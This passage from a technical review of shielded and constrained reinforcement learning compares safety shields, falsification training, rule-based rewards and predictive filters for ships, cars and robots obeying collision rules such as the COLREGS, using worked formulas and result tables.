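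The rule-reward agent had the higher of these two figures, so the penalty for dangerous situations did not improve compliance in the recorded encounters.

### How good was the rule reward?

The penalty comes from earlier work by Meyer and others on learning ships. If d is the distance to the other ship, v the speed at which that ship approaches and φ the angle between the ego vessel's bow and the direction to the other ship, the penalty is

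α / (1 + exp(γ|φ|)) · exp((ζ_v·v − ζ_d)·d),

where α, γ, ζ_v and ζ_d are constants. For γ above zero, it is largest for a ship straight ahead, and it rises with the speed of approach. The formula contains no deadline, no minimum turn and no duty to hold course. A stand-on vessel that correctly holds its course pays more and more as the other ship approaches. Only the size of φ matters, so with fixed constants a ship on the left costs as much as one on the right, although the duties are opposite.

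This penalizes danger directly and COLREGS violations only indirectly. Krasowski and Althoff chose it because it is common in research on reinforcement learning for ships, so the comparison is fair to that practice. A reward that checks the rule formulas directly might do better.

The unshielded agents also had less information than the shield. They received the other ship's distance, bearing and rate of change of distance, but not its heading or speed, and their networks had no memory. One such observation isn't enough to tell whether two ships will collide. A ship 3 kilometres off the starboard bow and closing at 5 metres per second might pass ahead, pass behind or hit. The shield can distinguish these cases because it receives the other ship's full state. Better inputs might close part of the gap, so the strongest evidence for learned compliance has to come from studies that give the agent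 a better reward and better information.

### Training on encounters that break the rules

Müller and colleagues, two of whom also developed the ship shield, gave their agent the other ship's speed and relative heading and a network with memory. They also penalized it whenever it violated a give-way formula. The penalty came late because the program could evaluate the formula only 210 seconds after an encounter began, when the deadline for ending the collision course had passed.

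They also changed the encounters. In each round of training, a program draws 16 starting situations and searches for ways to steer the other ship that make the current policy break a rule, simulating each situation up to 320 times. The other ship has to fulfill its own duties, so any violation is the agent's fault. The resulting encounters go into a pool of 1,024, replacing the oldest, and the agent trains on random draws from the pool. As the agent improves, the search has to find new weaknesses. This method is called falsification because each encounter disproves the claim that the policy obeys the rule.

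The argument for falsification, a targeted search for encounters where the policy fails, is strongest when violations are rare. If a policy fails in one random encounter out of 10,000, random training runs through about 9,999 encounters for each one that shows the error. Müller and colleagues argue that a targeted search takes roughly the same effort however rare failures are, so its advantage over random training grows as compliance improves. Falsification also needs no verified action set and, unlike the ship shield, works with continuous steering.

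The researchers trained one agent on random encounters and three on falsifying encounters, each with a different search algorithm. All four trained for 20 million steps with ten seeds. The learning algorithm's settings came from 90 tuning runs with random encounters, so they favoured the first agent. The tests used 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 from the pools of falsifying encounters.

| | Trained on random encounters | Trained on falsifying encounters |
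|---|---|---|
| Random tests: had to give way | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random tests: broke a rule | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Falsifying tests: had to give way | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Falsifying tests: complied when they had to give way | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Falsifying tests: broke a rule | 42.4% | about 13% |

Training on such encounters cut the share of voyages with a violation in the hard tests by more than two thirds. Some of these tests came from the same pools the improved agents had trained on, which gave those agents an advantage, but they still broke a rule in more than one voyage in eight.

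In the random tests, violations per voyage fell by only 14% to 21%. The improved agents complied more reliably when they had to give way, but they also had to give way more often. Müller and colleagues see this increase as a sign that the agents engage with the rules instead of avoiding encounters. That may be so, but the reduction is still small for someone who wants few violations per voyage.

The improved agents also arrived about 30 percentage points less often, whereas the shield reduced arrivals by 4.4 points, although the two simulations differ too much for a direct comparison. Müller and colleagues end an episode as soon as the ships come within 1.8 kilometres of each other, so an agent has to make wide detours. In the falsifying tests, each of the four agents arrived in only 26% to 31% of cases.

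In sample voyages, the improved agent makes larger turns when crossing and overtaking. When an agent broke a rule, it often sailed for the goal without attempting a manoeuvre. This was less common among the agents trained on falsifying encounters. Müller and colleagues don't present their method as a replacement for a shield, and they recommend combining the trained policy with a safeguard to guarantee compliance. They list a provable fallback controller and a shield for continuous actions as future work.

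### Looking beyond the planning horizon

A car may obey every rule in its current plan and still be heading for a violation. Suppose it is overtaking a long truck on a two-lane motorway, and a no-overtaking sign is further ahead. A planner that computes only the next two seconds detects no violation until the sign is close, and by then the truck is blocking the car from moving back into the right lane. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to recognise such situations earlier.

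They keep the critic, the network that estimates future reward, but replace the actor with an ordinary motion planner. The planner generates two-second paths, discards those that would cause a collision or that the car can't physically drive, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The reward is the robustness of a traffic rule, meaning the margin by which the car obeys it, plus a bonus for progress. The critic therefore learns to estimate how well the car will obey the rule and make progress later on. The planner subtracts this estimate from the cost of each path, so it favours paths with better expected outcomes beyond the two seconds it plans.

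Huang and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of three German motorway rules: to keep a safe distance, not to drive faster than the traffic on the left, and to stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign. Training took 20,000 steps per rule and used 100 scenes from the highD recordings, to which they added the signs by hand. The planner needs no training, so the car drives sensibly from the start, while an untrained neural actor would keep leaving the road.

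Their main evidence is a set of maps showing how favourably the critic rates each position on the road. For a sign at the 300-metre mark, the rule's robustness drops at 250 metres in every lane, because the monitor detects the sign from 50 metres away. The critic's rating starts to fall at about 230 metres, and earlier in the left lane than in the right, which is sensible because a car on the left needs more time to move back to the right.

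But the extra warning is only 20 metres, or 0.8 seconds at 25 metres per second. A car travelling 5 metres per second faster than a 15-metre truck needs about four seconds to pass it. The critic's first warning comes 2.8 seconds before the car reaches the sign, which can be too late in the case that motivates the method.

For the safe-distance rule, the critic's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in rewards. Its predictions for the rule about traffic on the left remained unstable, probably because that rule depends on the speeds of many other cars. The maps show that the critic has learned something about the future. Huang and colleagues say their method outperforms a planner that evaluates only the current robustness, but they report no violation rates for either, so it is unclear whether the car breaks fewer rules.

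The method's planner can still choose a path that the critic rates badly if every other path is worse for comfort or progress. A shield could forbid such paths, and the critic might then keep the car out of situations where the shield leaves it little choice.

### Violations as a budget

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess how large it should be. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm adjust the penalty during training. (LTL stands for linear temporal logic.) As with a shield, a program translates each rule into an automaton, but this automaton merely adds a penalty when the agent breaks the rule.

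The agent then maximises its reward on condition that the average cost J stays within a budget d. A multiplier λ sets the price of a violation, and after each round of training the algorithm changes it to

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls when it is under.

Unlike a shield, a rule-based reward needs no safety model and no computation of safe actions. In the CARLA driving simulator, it lengthened training by less than 1%, far less than the shield for lane changes did. It also gives the agent a signal about rules that no shield could enforce step by step, such as a requirement to eventually reach a place.

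Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps with three seeds:

| Agent | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| Budget without temporal rules | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| Temporal rules, budget 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| Temporal rules, budget 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| "PPO-Shielding" | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 |

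A fall from 0.262 to 0.143 is a reduction of 45%, but it is based on three runs per agent. If the ± values are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so a difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. But the agent with the strict budget had more collisions in absolute terms, averaging 154 compared with 8 for plain PPO. None of the agents could drive well, as even the best completed less than a quarter of its route.

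The agent also exceeded the strict budget, with an average cost of 0.25, more than twelve times the permitted 0.02. By the end of training, λ had risen only to 0.03, so the penalty for a violation was still too low to matter much. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rule against collisions and kept the others, the collision rate was 0.159, close to the result with all rules. It's therefore unclear how much the logical formulas contributed.

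In their second test, a robot moved among coloured zones. It hit a wall in 4.3% and 4.7% of cases with the two versions that had temporal rules, and in 3.7% with plain PPO. These differences are also within the spread between runs.

The comparison with shielding is weak evidence about provable shields. The agent called "PPO-Shielding" hit a wall in 12% of cases, and a shield with a correct model and a verified action in every state would have prevented all of these collisions. Zhang and colleagues prove that training with their own method converges near a point where small changes to the policy or the penalty weight bring no further improvement. This doesn't rule out violations at that point, and a budget above zero permits some.

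### A predictive filter around a learned ship

Other researchers also correct actions but drop the traffic rules. A predictive safety filter takes the action a policy proposes and computes the smallest change that keeps the ship clear of obstacles for a certain time and leaves it in a state from which it can stay safe. This is the projection method, with a prediction in place of a precomputed safe region. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) put such a filter around a PPO agent that steers a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship.

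The filter looks 25 seconds ahead and takes less than 10 milliseconds per decision. It accounts for wind and current, which the ship shield does not, and it can handle islands and several ships at once. It assumes that other ships hold their course and speed, and it does not include any of the COLREGS.

In random environments with stationary obstacles, the unfiltered agent crashed in about 40% of episodes during the first 200,000 training steps, while the filtered one never crashed. With moving ships, the filter at first failed to prevent some collisions because it received only distances measured by a laser scanner. The collisions stopped once it also received the positions and speeds of nearby ships. The unfiltered agent never received the speeds, which Vaaler and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparison slightly unfair.

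After training, each agent ran 100 new episodes per setting. The unfiltered agent collided in 2% to 5% of episodes and the filtered agent in none. Further tests used real terrain and recorded ship tracks from three areas around the Trondheim fjord. On a straight crossing of the fjord, the unfiltered agent collided in 17% of runs and the filtered agent in none. Across all three areas, the filtered agent collided three times in 300 runs.

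One of those collisions happened because a recorded ship turned to starboard, towards the agent, when the filter had predicted that it would sail straight on. By then the ships were too close for the agent to avoid it. Krasowski and Althoff also assume that other ships sail straight when they plan give-way manoeuvres, but their emergency check allows for such a turn within the limits of its model. The filter of Vaaler and colleagues has no such check. It also treats its distance limits as soft constraints, so the computation always returns an answer, even when no safe action exists.

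Among the hundreds of small islands in the third area, the filtered ship sometimes got stuck even though a route to the goal existed. The safety distance closed off every passage ahead, and the agent had not learned to turn back and look for another route because its training rarely required it.

Vaaler and colleagues also tested what agents learn behind a filter by training them with it on and then switching it off for 100 tests with stationary obstacles. Only 23% of the runs were free of collisions when the reward contained no penalty for coming close to obstacles or for needing a correction. A penalty for corrections raised this to 94%, and a penalty for being close to obstacles raised it to 99%. With a suitable reward, an agent trained behind a shield can therefore learn most of the safe behaviour itself, at least around stationary obstacles, whereas the lane-changing cars remained dependent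 on their shield.

### Preventing collisions and following the rules

A filter that minimizes changes to the agent's actions also intervenes as late as possible. Vaaler and colleagues observed that their filter doesn't change the agent's action until the last step at which it can still prevent a collision. Such a filter can keep two ships apart and still break the COLREGS, which require early and substantial action.

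*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference, although its boats follow programmed behaviours rather than a learned policy. Small uncrewed boats crossed a circle 64 metres wide at the same time, each heading for the opposite side at 1 to 2 metres per second. The experiment simulated 100,000 encounters for each of three set-ups: boats with only COLREGS-based behaviours, boats with only a filter that assumes the worst possible action by every other boat, and boats with both.

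| Set-up | Closer than 10 m | Collisions (closer than 3 m) | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGS behaviours only | 929 | 34 | +22% | +3.6% |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | +24% | +25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | +21% | +5.4% |

The filter eliminated the collisions, but boats that used it without the COLREGS took long detours. Boats that used both travelled only slightly farther than those that used the COLREGS alone, and had the fewest near misses. Paine and colleagues explain that the COLREGS behaviours made boats slow down and let an encounter resolve itself.

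The formula behind the filter shows why it acts late. It is a control barrier function, h = d² − 15², where d is the distance between two boats in metres. The filter requires that h never fall faster than at the rate h per second. If the boats approach each other at speed c, then h falls at the rate 2dc, so the condition is

2dc ≤ d² − 225.

Two boats heading straight for each other at 2 metres per second each have c = 4. Ignoring their rotation, the condition first restricts them when they are about 19.5 metres apart. The COLREGS behaviours start to influence the steering at 30 metres, when there is more room for a small change of course or speed. By the time the filter intervenes, only a sharp manoeuvre is enough.

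The filter's safety radius was 15 metres, so the 13 near misses in the combined set-up still breached that limit. If no combination of thrust and rudder satisfies the condition, the program relaxes it as little as possible and steers the boat back out. The filter's model leaves out wind, currents and the delay before a boat responds. The filter prevented every collision in the simulation, but it does not give a hard guarantee.

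Paine and colleagues then tested three different uncrewed boats on the water with a small boat whose driver sometimes deliberately ignored the COLREGS and tried to go straight across. No boats collided in about an hour of crossings. In one round with only the filter switched on, the largest uncrewed boat, 16 feet long, made several sharp turns and then turned around completely before it could continue across.

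## Can a shield be made less strict and still guarantee something?

A shield can be stricter than safety requires for four reasons, and each way of loosening it has a different effect on the guarantee.

| Source of strictness | Example | How to relax it | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case prediction | An emergency begins if the other vessel could reach the ego vessel's path | Weigh each movement by its probability | A statement about risk, if the probabilities are right |
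| A cautious model | A car must always assume the braking power it has on a wet road | Measure the true values while driving | The same rule, with a small chosen probability of failure |
| Few actions to choose from | The ship has three turning rates for a give-way manoeuvre | Check more actions | Unchanged |
| A rule with one legal action | A stand-on vessel must hold course and speed | Change the rule, or rank another above it | Compliance with the new rules |

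Checking more actions has the fewest drawbacks. A wider search could find compliant give-way manoeuvres that the ship's program now misses. It would take more computing time, but the proof would stay the same, because the agent would still receive only actions that passed the check.

A wider search doesn't help a stand-on vessel, so the designer has to change the rule. For example, a shield built on Pedersen and colleagues' version of Rule 17 could let the agent choose freely for two minutes before it has to manoeuvre, and still offer a hard guarantee.

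### Comparing each action with the safest one

Under a worst-case prediction, an unlikely movement restricts the agent as much as a likely one. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead. For each action a, a program computes val(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. This assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. If optval is the smallest of these values in the current state, the shield permits a when

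δ · val(a) ≤ optval.

The designer chooses the threshold δ between 0 and 1. The shield allows an action only if it is at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action.

For example, suppose a car approaches a junction where another driver may or may not stop:

| Action | Risk of collision | δ = 0.8 (limit 1.25%) | δ = 0.5 (limit 2%) |
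|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1% | permitted | permitted |
| Hold speed | 1.5% | blocked | permitted |
| Accelerate | 4% | blocked | blocked |

The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a permitted action. But the shield's strictness depends on how risky that safest action is. If braking carries no risk, optval is zero and only riskless actions pass for any δ above zero, which makes the shield as strict as a classical one. If braking is the safest action but carries a 30% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits an action with a 60% risk.

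An absolute threshold λ avoids both effects. The shield permits every action with a risk of at most λ. If no action qualifies, it permits only the safest one. With λ = 2%, the car in the table may brake or hold its speed. If braking had a risk of 30% and every other action a higher risk, the car could only brake.

A probabilistic shield also needs to know how often another vessel makes each movement, whereas set-based prediction needs only the limits of what the vessel can do. Jansen and colleagues estimate these frequencies by counting an opponent's moves in small training environments. If a driver behaves differently from those observed, the computed risks are wrong, even if the model includes every movement the driver makes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers how to learn such probabilistic models.

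*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the division between safe and unsafe actions with a shield that combines the agent's policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy. Learning algorithms can compute derivatives through this shield, which helps training, but the shield no longer firmly blocks unsafe actions, which a hard guarantee requires.

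### Small risks add up

Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield never removes the safest action, so the lowest achievable risk is the same with the shield as without it. But the agent doesn't have to take that action. If it accepts an additional 0.1% risk of collision at every decision, a ship that decides every ten seconds makes 360 decisions an hour, and its chance of a collision within the hour is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 30%. A car that decides every 0.4 seconds makes 9,000 decisions an hour, and a collision within the hour is almost certain.

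To limit total risk, a shield has to track the risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Their optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that didn't arise, and it intervenes once the risk taken exceeds the budget. Their pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations, and it permits risky actions only after the agent has acted cautiously enough.

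In one of their examples, an agent makes three moves. Each of the first two can be riskless or carry a 10% risk of disaster, and the last always carries a 10% risk. The total risk therefore lies between 10% and 27.1%, and the limit is 20%. The optimistic shield has a budget of 10 percentage points, the difference between the minimum and the limit. The pessimistic shield requires 7.1 points of caution, the difference between the maximum and the limit. If the agent starts by choosing between the risky and the riskless move at random, it uses 4.5 points of risk and shows 4.05 points of caution, so the optimistic shield permits this choice and the pessimistic one doesn't.

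Only the pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. The optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and can let the total risk exceed the limit.

A shield can't always enforce a limit on the probability of disaster while leaving alone every policy that meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 50%, and chance sends an agent to place A or place B with equal probability. In each place, the agent can take a harmless action or a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action only in A stays within the limit, and so does a policy that takes it only in B. During a single run, the shield observes only one of the two places, so it can't tell these policies from one that takes the fatal action in both. If it leaves the first two alone, it must also permit the third, which always ends in disaster.

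The shield therefore has to permit some risks and block others. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add choices from a log of earlier runs, one at a time. They keep an addition only if the riskiest policy that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. This guarantees a bound on total risk, and in their experiments these shields were much more permissive than the other safe ones. But a permissive shield can need a very large log. The shield must also stay fixed during each run, because changing it partway through can break the bound even if each version is safe by itself.

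### What a looser threshold earns

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Over 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%, because the shield looked ten steps ahead, which wasn't far enough to prevent the ghosts from surrounding the player. When the agent stopped making progress, the program lowered the threshold δ, then restored it once progress resumed. The experiments compare play with and without a shield, so they don't show how changing the threshold affects the reward.

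An online shield computes risks while the agent is running, not in advance. Research on online shields began with *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), which the same researchers extended in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The experiments use a two-player version of the game *Snake*. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each turn at the next crossing, taking account of everything the opponent might do in the meantime. On the tested map, looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, whereas Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to prepare their largest *Pac-Man* shield in advance. But an online shield's computing time has no guaranteed upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait for the answer, which a car in moving traffic often can't.

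In training, an agent with λ = 0.01 earned slightly less reward than one with λ = 0.5. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to collect its own apples and win. For a second agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off the opponent, Könighofer and colleagues counted the wins in 1,000 games after training:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield (λ = 0.01) |
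|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| λ = 0.01, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| λ = 0.5, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the last two agents differ by six wins, which is within chance variation, so the threshold used in training made little difference to the final result. In *Snake*, a collision also loses the game, so safety and reward mostly coincide. A car waiting at a busy junction might gain more from a looser threshold, but these experiments don't measure that.

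### Bounds that tighten with measurements

If a shield is strict because its model is cautious, the agent can measure what the designer didn't know. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* explains this with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train slows down at a rate of at least

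b = θ_min · B − φ_max,

where θ_min is a lower bound on θ and φ_max an upper bound on φ. From speed v it stops within v²/(2b). The shield permits an acceleration only if the train could carry it out until the next decision and still stop in time at rate b.

The proof treats the two bounds as symbols, so it holds for any valid values. An engineer proves the formula once, and the program can tighten the bounds during the journey without a new proof. Suppose the train travels at 30 metres per second and the braking bound b is initially 0.5 metres per second squared. The shield then has to reserve 900 metres for stopping. If measurements raise b to 0.8, about 560 metres are enough. The method also requires a proof that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

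Measurements are noisy, so no bound derived from them is certain. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second squared, a bound from one measurement needs a margin of about 1.04 to keep its probability of error to one in ten million. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the margin to about 0.1. The program deducts each bound's probability of error from a safety budget. A budget of one in a million for the whole operation, for example, allows ten such bounds. When the budget is used up, the train keeps the bounds it has and stops improving them.

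The statistics would be wrong if the agent could pick favourable measurements. The part of the agent that decides how to combine measurements must therefore not have access to their values, and the program must not reuse a measurement for a later decision.

A second version of the example deals with a track whose slope changes, so a measurement applies only near the place where the train made it. If the effect of the slope can change by at most 0.0001 metres per second squared per metre of track, the program adds 0.1 to the margin for every kilometre travelled. Fulton and Platzer's method had no such protection against conditions that change along the way.

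The researchers applied the approach to four case studies, and they believe they are the first to have agents learn how to use their safety budgets. This method stays closer to a hard guarantee than the other ways of relaxing a shield, because the rule stays the same and the designer sets the probability of failure in advance.

### Shields that push towards a goal

A more permissive shield gives the agent more freedom to reach its goal but doesn't ensure that the agent gets there. In Vaaler and colleagues' work, a ship with a safety filter got stuck among islands even though a route existed. To guarantee progress, a shield must also enforce a liveness property.

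Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, do this for finished policies that pick actions at random with learned probabilities. Before the robot starts, a program solves a game and marks three kinds of moves: moves the robot must never make, moves it must eventually stop making, and groups of moves from which it must keep choosing if it keeps returning to the places where they are available. While the robot runs, the shield adjusts the policy's probabilities. For a move that leads towards the goal, it uses the weight

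p + γ · n,

where p is the policy's own probability and n counts how often the robot could have made such a move since it last did. The shield then scales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a robot stays near a source of reward with probability 90% and leaves for its charging station with probability 10%. With γ = 0.1, after ten missed opportunities the weight for leaving is 1.1 and the probability is 1.1/2, or 55%. With γ = 0.01, the probability is 18%. The shield also removes any move whose probability falls to or below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 5% and γ = 0.1, the robot must leave after at most 170 missed opportunities. An operator can change γ at any time, for example when the battery runs low.

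Anand and colleagues prove that the robot achieves its goal for any γ above zero, as long as it starts where the goal is achievable. If the robot can also get from every state to every other, a small enough γ keeps the average reward as close to the original as the designer likes, at least for goals of the form "visit this region again and again".

The robot can keep its reward almost unchanged because a liveness property has no deadline, so it may visit the charging station very rarely. A policy that gives every move some probability would keep returning to the station even without a shield. The shield adds control over how often the robot returns.

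Anand and colleagues tested this on 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side, where each robot took 100,000 steps. At a similar average reward, the shielded robots visited the goal region much more often than robots whose policies had only been made somewhat more random. Raising γ increased visits and lowered the reward, which fell faster when the goal was far from the rewarding cells. They didn't compare their shield with earlier ones because the software was not accessible. They also tested it on a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely anywhere, using the shield to make it land on the pad.

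### Tasks with deadlines

In traffic, "eventually" is rarely enough. A ship that must turn within 130 seconds needs a shield that tracks the time. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, present such a method for robots that must reach moving targets on time. It uses a control barrier function, in this case the time to spare:

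h = τ − (D + w·τ) / (u − d)

Here τ is the time left, D the distance to the target, w the target's top speed, u the robot's top speed and d the strongest disturbance. The formula assumes that the target moves away from the robot at full speed until the deadline. For example, suppose a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second faces disturbances of up to 0.2 metres per second and has 60 seconds to reach a charger 30 metres away that can move at 0.6 metres per second. It has 60 − 66/1.8, or about 23 seconds, to spare. If the charger is 60 metres away with 60 seconds left, the robot has about 7 seconds to spare.

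At each step, the program finds the smallest correction to the agent's action that keeps h from falling too quickly towards zero. When there are several tasks, it first looks for an order in which the robot can complete them all on time, then acts on the task with the least time to spare.

In the first test, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps. It did so in 99.56% of cases during training. In the second, it had to reach two randomly moving targets in set periods, stay ten steps at each, and visit a charger every 110 steps. It succeeded in 95.2% of cases. Both agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one, and the agent with more tasks earned the least.

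The failures were mostly late arrivals. When the robot's speed limit makes the condition impossible to meet, the program relaxes it as little as possible. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, but it depends on how much the condition had to be relaxed, so it doesn't fix a maximum delay in advance. Their model also lets the robot move in any direction immediately. A ship would need extra time to turn, and they leave a full analysis of such vehicles to future work.

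### Repairing a broken assumption

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield stops blocking actions when the surroundings do something its model excludes. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the specification instead. GR(1) is a class of temporal logic formulas of the form "if the surroundings meet these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Programs can compute shields for these formulas comparatively quickly.

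A monitor watches for events that contradict an assumption. When it detects one, the agent pauses and the repair begins:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what just happened.
2. A second program tests whether the system can still meet its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
3. If it can't, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well.
4. The second program computes a new shield.

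Georgescu and colleagues' main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water rises and must stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. The agents trained under that assumption and were then tested in a mine where it was false. The repair changed the first rule so that it no longer requires the pump to run when there is methane.

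| Controller | Average reward in the test | Share of runs that met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield for the original rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, penalties for violations (PPO-Lagrangian) | −691 | 1% |
| Learning agent, repaired shield | −765 | 100% |

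The repaired shield achieved full compliance with little loss of reward compared with the fixed shield. In a second test, the submarine in *Seaquest* began to use oxygen twice as fast as the model assumed once its supply fell to a certain level. Agents with the repaired shield always met the oxygen rule, while those with the original shield almost never did. The repair kept the oxygen rule and relaxed the duty to reach divers who were now too far away.

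In these results, "compliance" means compliance with the repaired rules. The new shield keeps the goals achievable but doesn't force the agent to pursue them. Georgescu and colleagues note that the repair can be slow for large specifications, which matters in traffic because a car at speed can't safely pause.

### When every useful plan breaks a rule

The conflict between high water and methane has counterparts on the road. If a parked car blocks a lane beside a solid line, a shield that enforces "never cross a solid line" without exception keeps the ego vehicle behind it. The ego vehicle then breaks no rule, but it can't reach its destination until the parked car moves.

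Minimum-violation planning handles such cases with a ranked rulebook. For each possible plan, the program measures by how much the plan violates each rule. It then compares two plans at the highest-ranked rule on which they differ, and the plan with the smaller violation wins. For the parked car, the comparison might look like this:

| Plan | Too close to oncoming traffic | Delay beyond one minute | Time across the line |
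|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the parked car | 0 s | 240 s | 0 s |
| Pass immediately | 2 s | 0 s | 5 s |
| Wait for a gap, then pass | 0 s | 0 s | 5 s |
| Wait for a gap, pass and return late | 0 s | 0 s | 9 s |

If the rules rank in the order of the columns, the best plan is to wait for a gap, pass, and return promptly. Passing immediately does worse on the first rule, and saving time cannot make up for that. A weighted sum of the violations would allow such a trade, just as enough arrivals could offset a collision in the ship's reward. If avoiding the solid line ranks above avoiding delay, the best plan is to stay put.

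The ranking has its own drawback, because even a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. A plan that saves one second of delay would rank higher even if it kept the car across the line for a minute longer. Designers can reduce this effect by giving rules a tolerance, such as the minute of delay allowed in the example.

A shield can use the same comparison. It treats the top rules as absolute and, for the others, permits only actions after which the smallest possible violation is still achievable. The proof for the top rules works as before. For the lower rules, "compliant" means no other plan the program considered would have done better under this ranking.

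This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of obeying the law, and it depends on who chose the ranking. Krasowski and Althoff could base most of their ranking for ships on the COLREGS, which determine when the duty to hold course ends. On the road, a court may disagree with a designer who ranks making progress above the rule against crossing a solid line.

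## What does the proof leave out?

Krasowski and Althoff prove that their ship obeys the rulebook under five assumptions: open water, two power-driven vessels, an exact model of the ship's own motion, error-free measurements of the other vessel, and no collision-avoidance rule in force at the start. A real voyage can break any of these assumptions, and some are much easier to relax than others.

### A third ship

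Suppose a tanker approaches the ego vessel from the left and a ferry approaches from the right, both on a collision course. The ego vessel must hold its course for the tanker but turn right for the ferry. The first rule allows only turns of less than 10 degrees and the second requires at least 20, so no course satisfies both unless the tanker gives way early.

The proof doesn't rule out this conflict. It shows that two given ships can be in only one kind of encounter at a time, but six ships form 15 pairs, and each pair can have its own duties.

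The rulebook ranks giving way above holding course, so a designer could apply that ranking across different ships. The ego vessel would then turn right for the ferry, which may well work. But if a faster ship is overtaking the ego vessel close on its right side while a third ship comes head-on, the ego vessel would also turn right under this ranking, across the overtaking ship's bow. Rule 2 of the COLREGS lets a crew depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, but it doesn't specify what to do instead.

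Krasowski and Althoff conclude that regulators must extend the COLREGS before anyone can verify behaviour in such encounters. A designer could already write a private rule for three ships and prove that a ship obeys it, but the other crews wouldn't know the rule, and collision rules only work if each crew can predict what the others will do.

In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) use a practical workaround in which each simulated ship responds to the conflict it detects first. Their six-ship demonstration doesn't test contradictory duties, because the conflicts form three separate pairs, two head-on and one crossing. They expect an emergency controller for more than two ships to be hard to design, because it would have to handle every possible combination of conflicts and still compute quickly.

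### Sailing boats, shallow water and late starts

A power-driven ship must normally keep clear of a sailing boat. If a sailing boat approaches from the left, however, the shield treats it as a power-driven vessel and makes the ego vessel hold its course when it should keep clear. In principle, this is simple to fix by adding a predicate for vessel type and a rule for each type. The ego vessel would then have to recognise the type, and many small boats carry no transmitter that broadcasts it.

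Near a coast, the search for a give-way manoeuvre could approve a turn that runs the ship aground, because it checks only for the other vessel. The program could be changed to also reject manoeuvres that enter shallow water, but then fewer would pass, and sometimes none. The emergency controller would need a redesign, because it steers for a point near the other vessel without searching for alternatives.

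The assumption about the start matters because a give-way duty arises only at the moment an encounter begins. If someone switches the system on in the middle of a crossing, the duty never arises, and the ship satisfies the formula by sailing straight on until the emergency check takes over. A ship that comes out of a fog bank at close range could cause the same problem. The designer could let the duty begin whenever a crossing exists, but there may then be too little time left for a compliant turn.

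### Errors in what the ship measures

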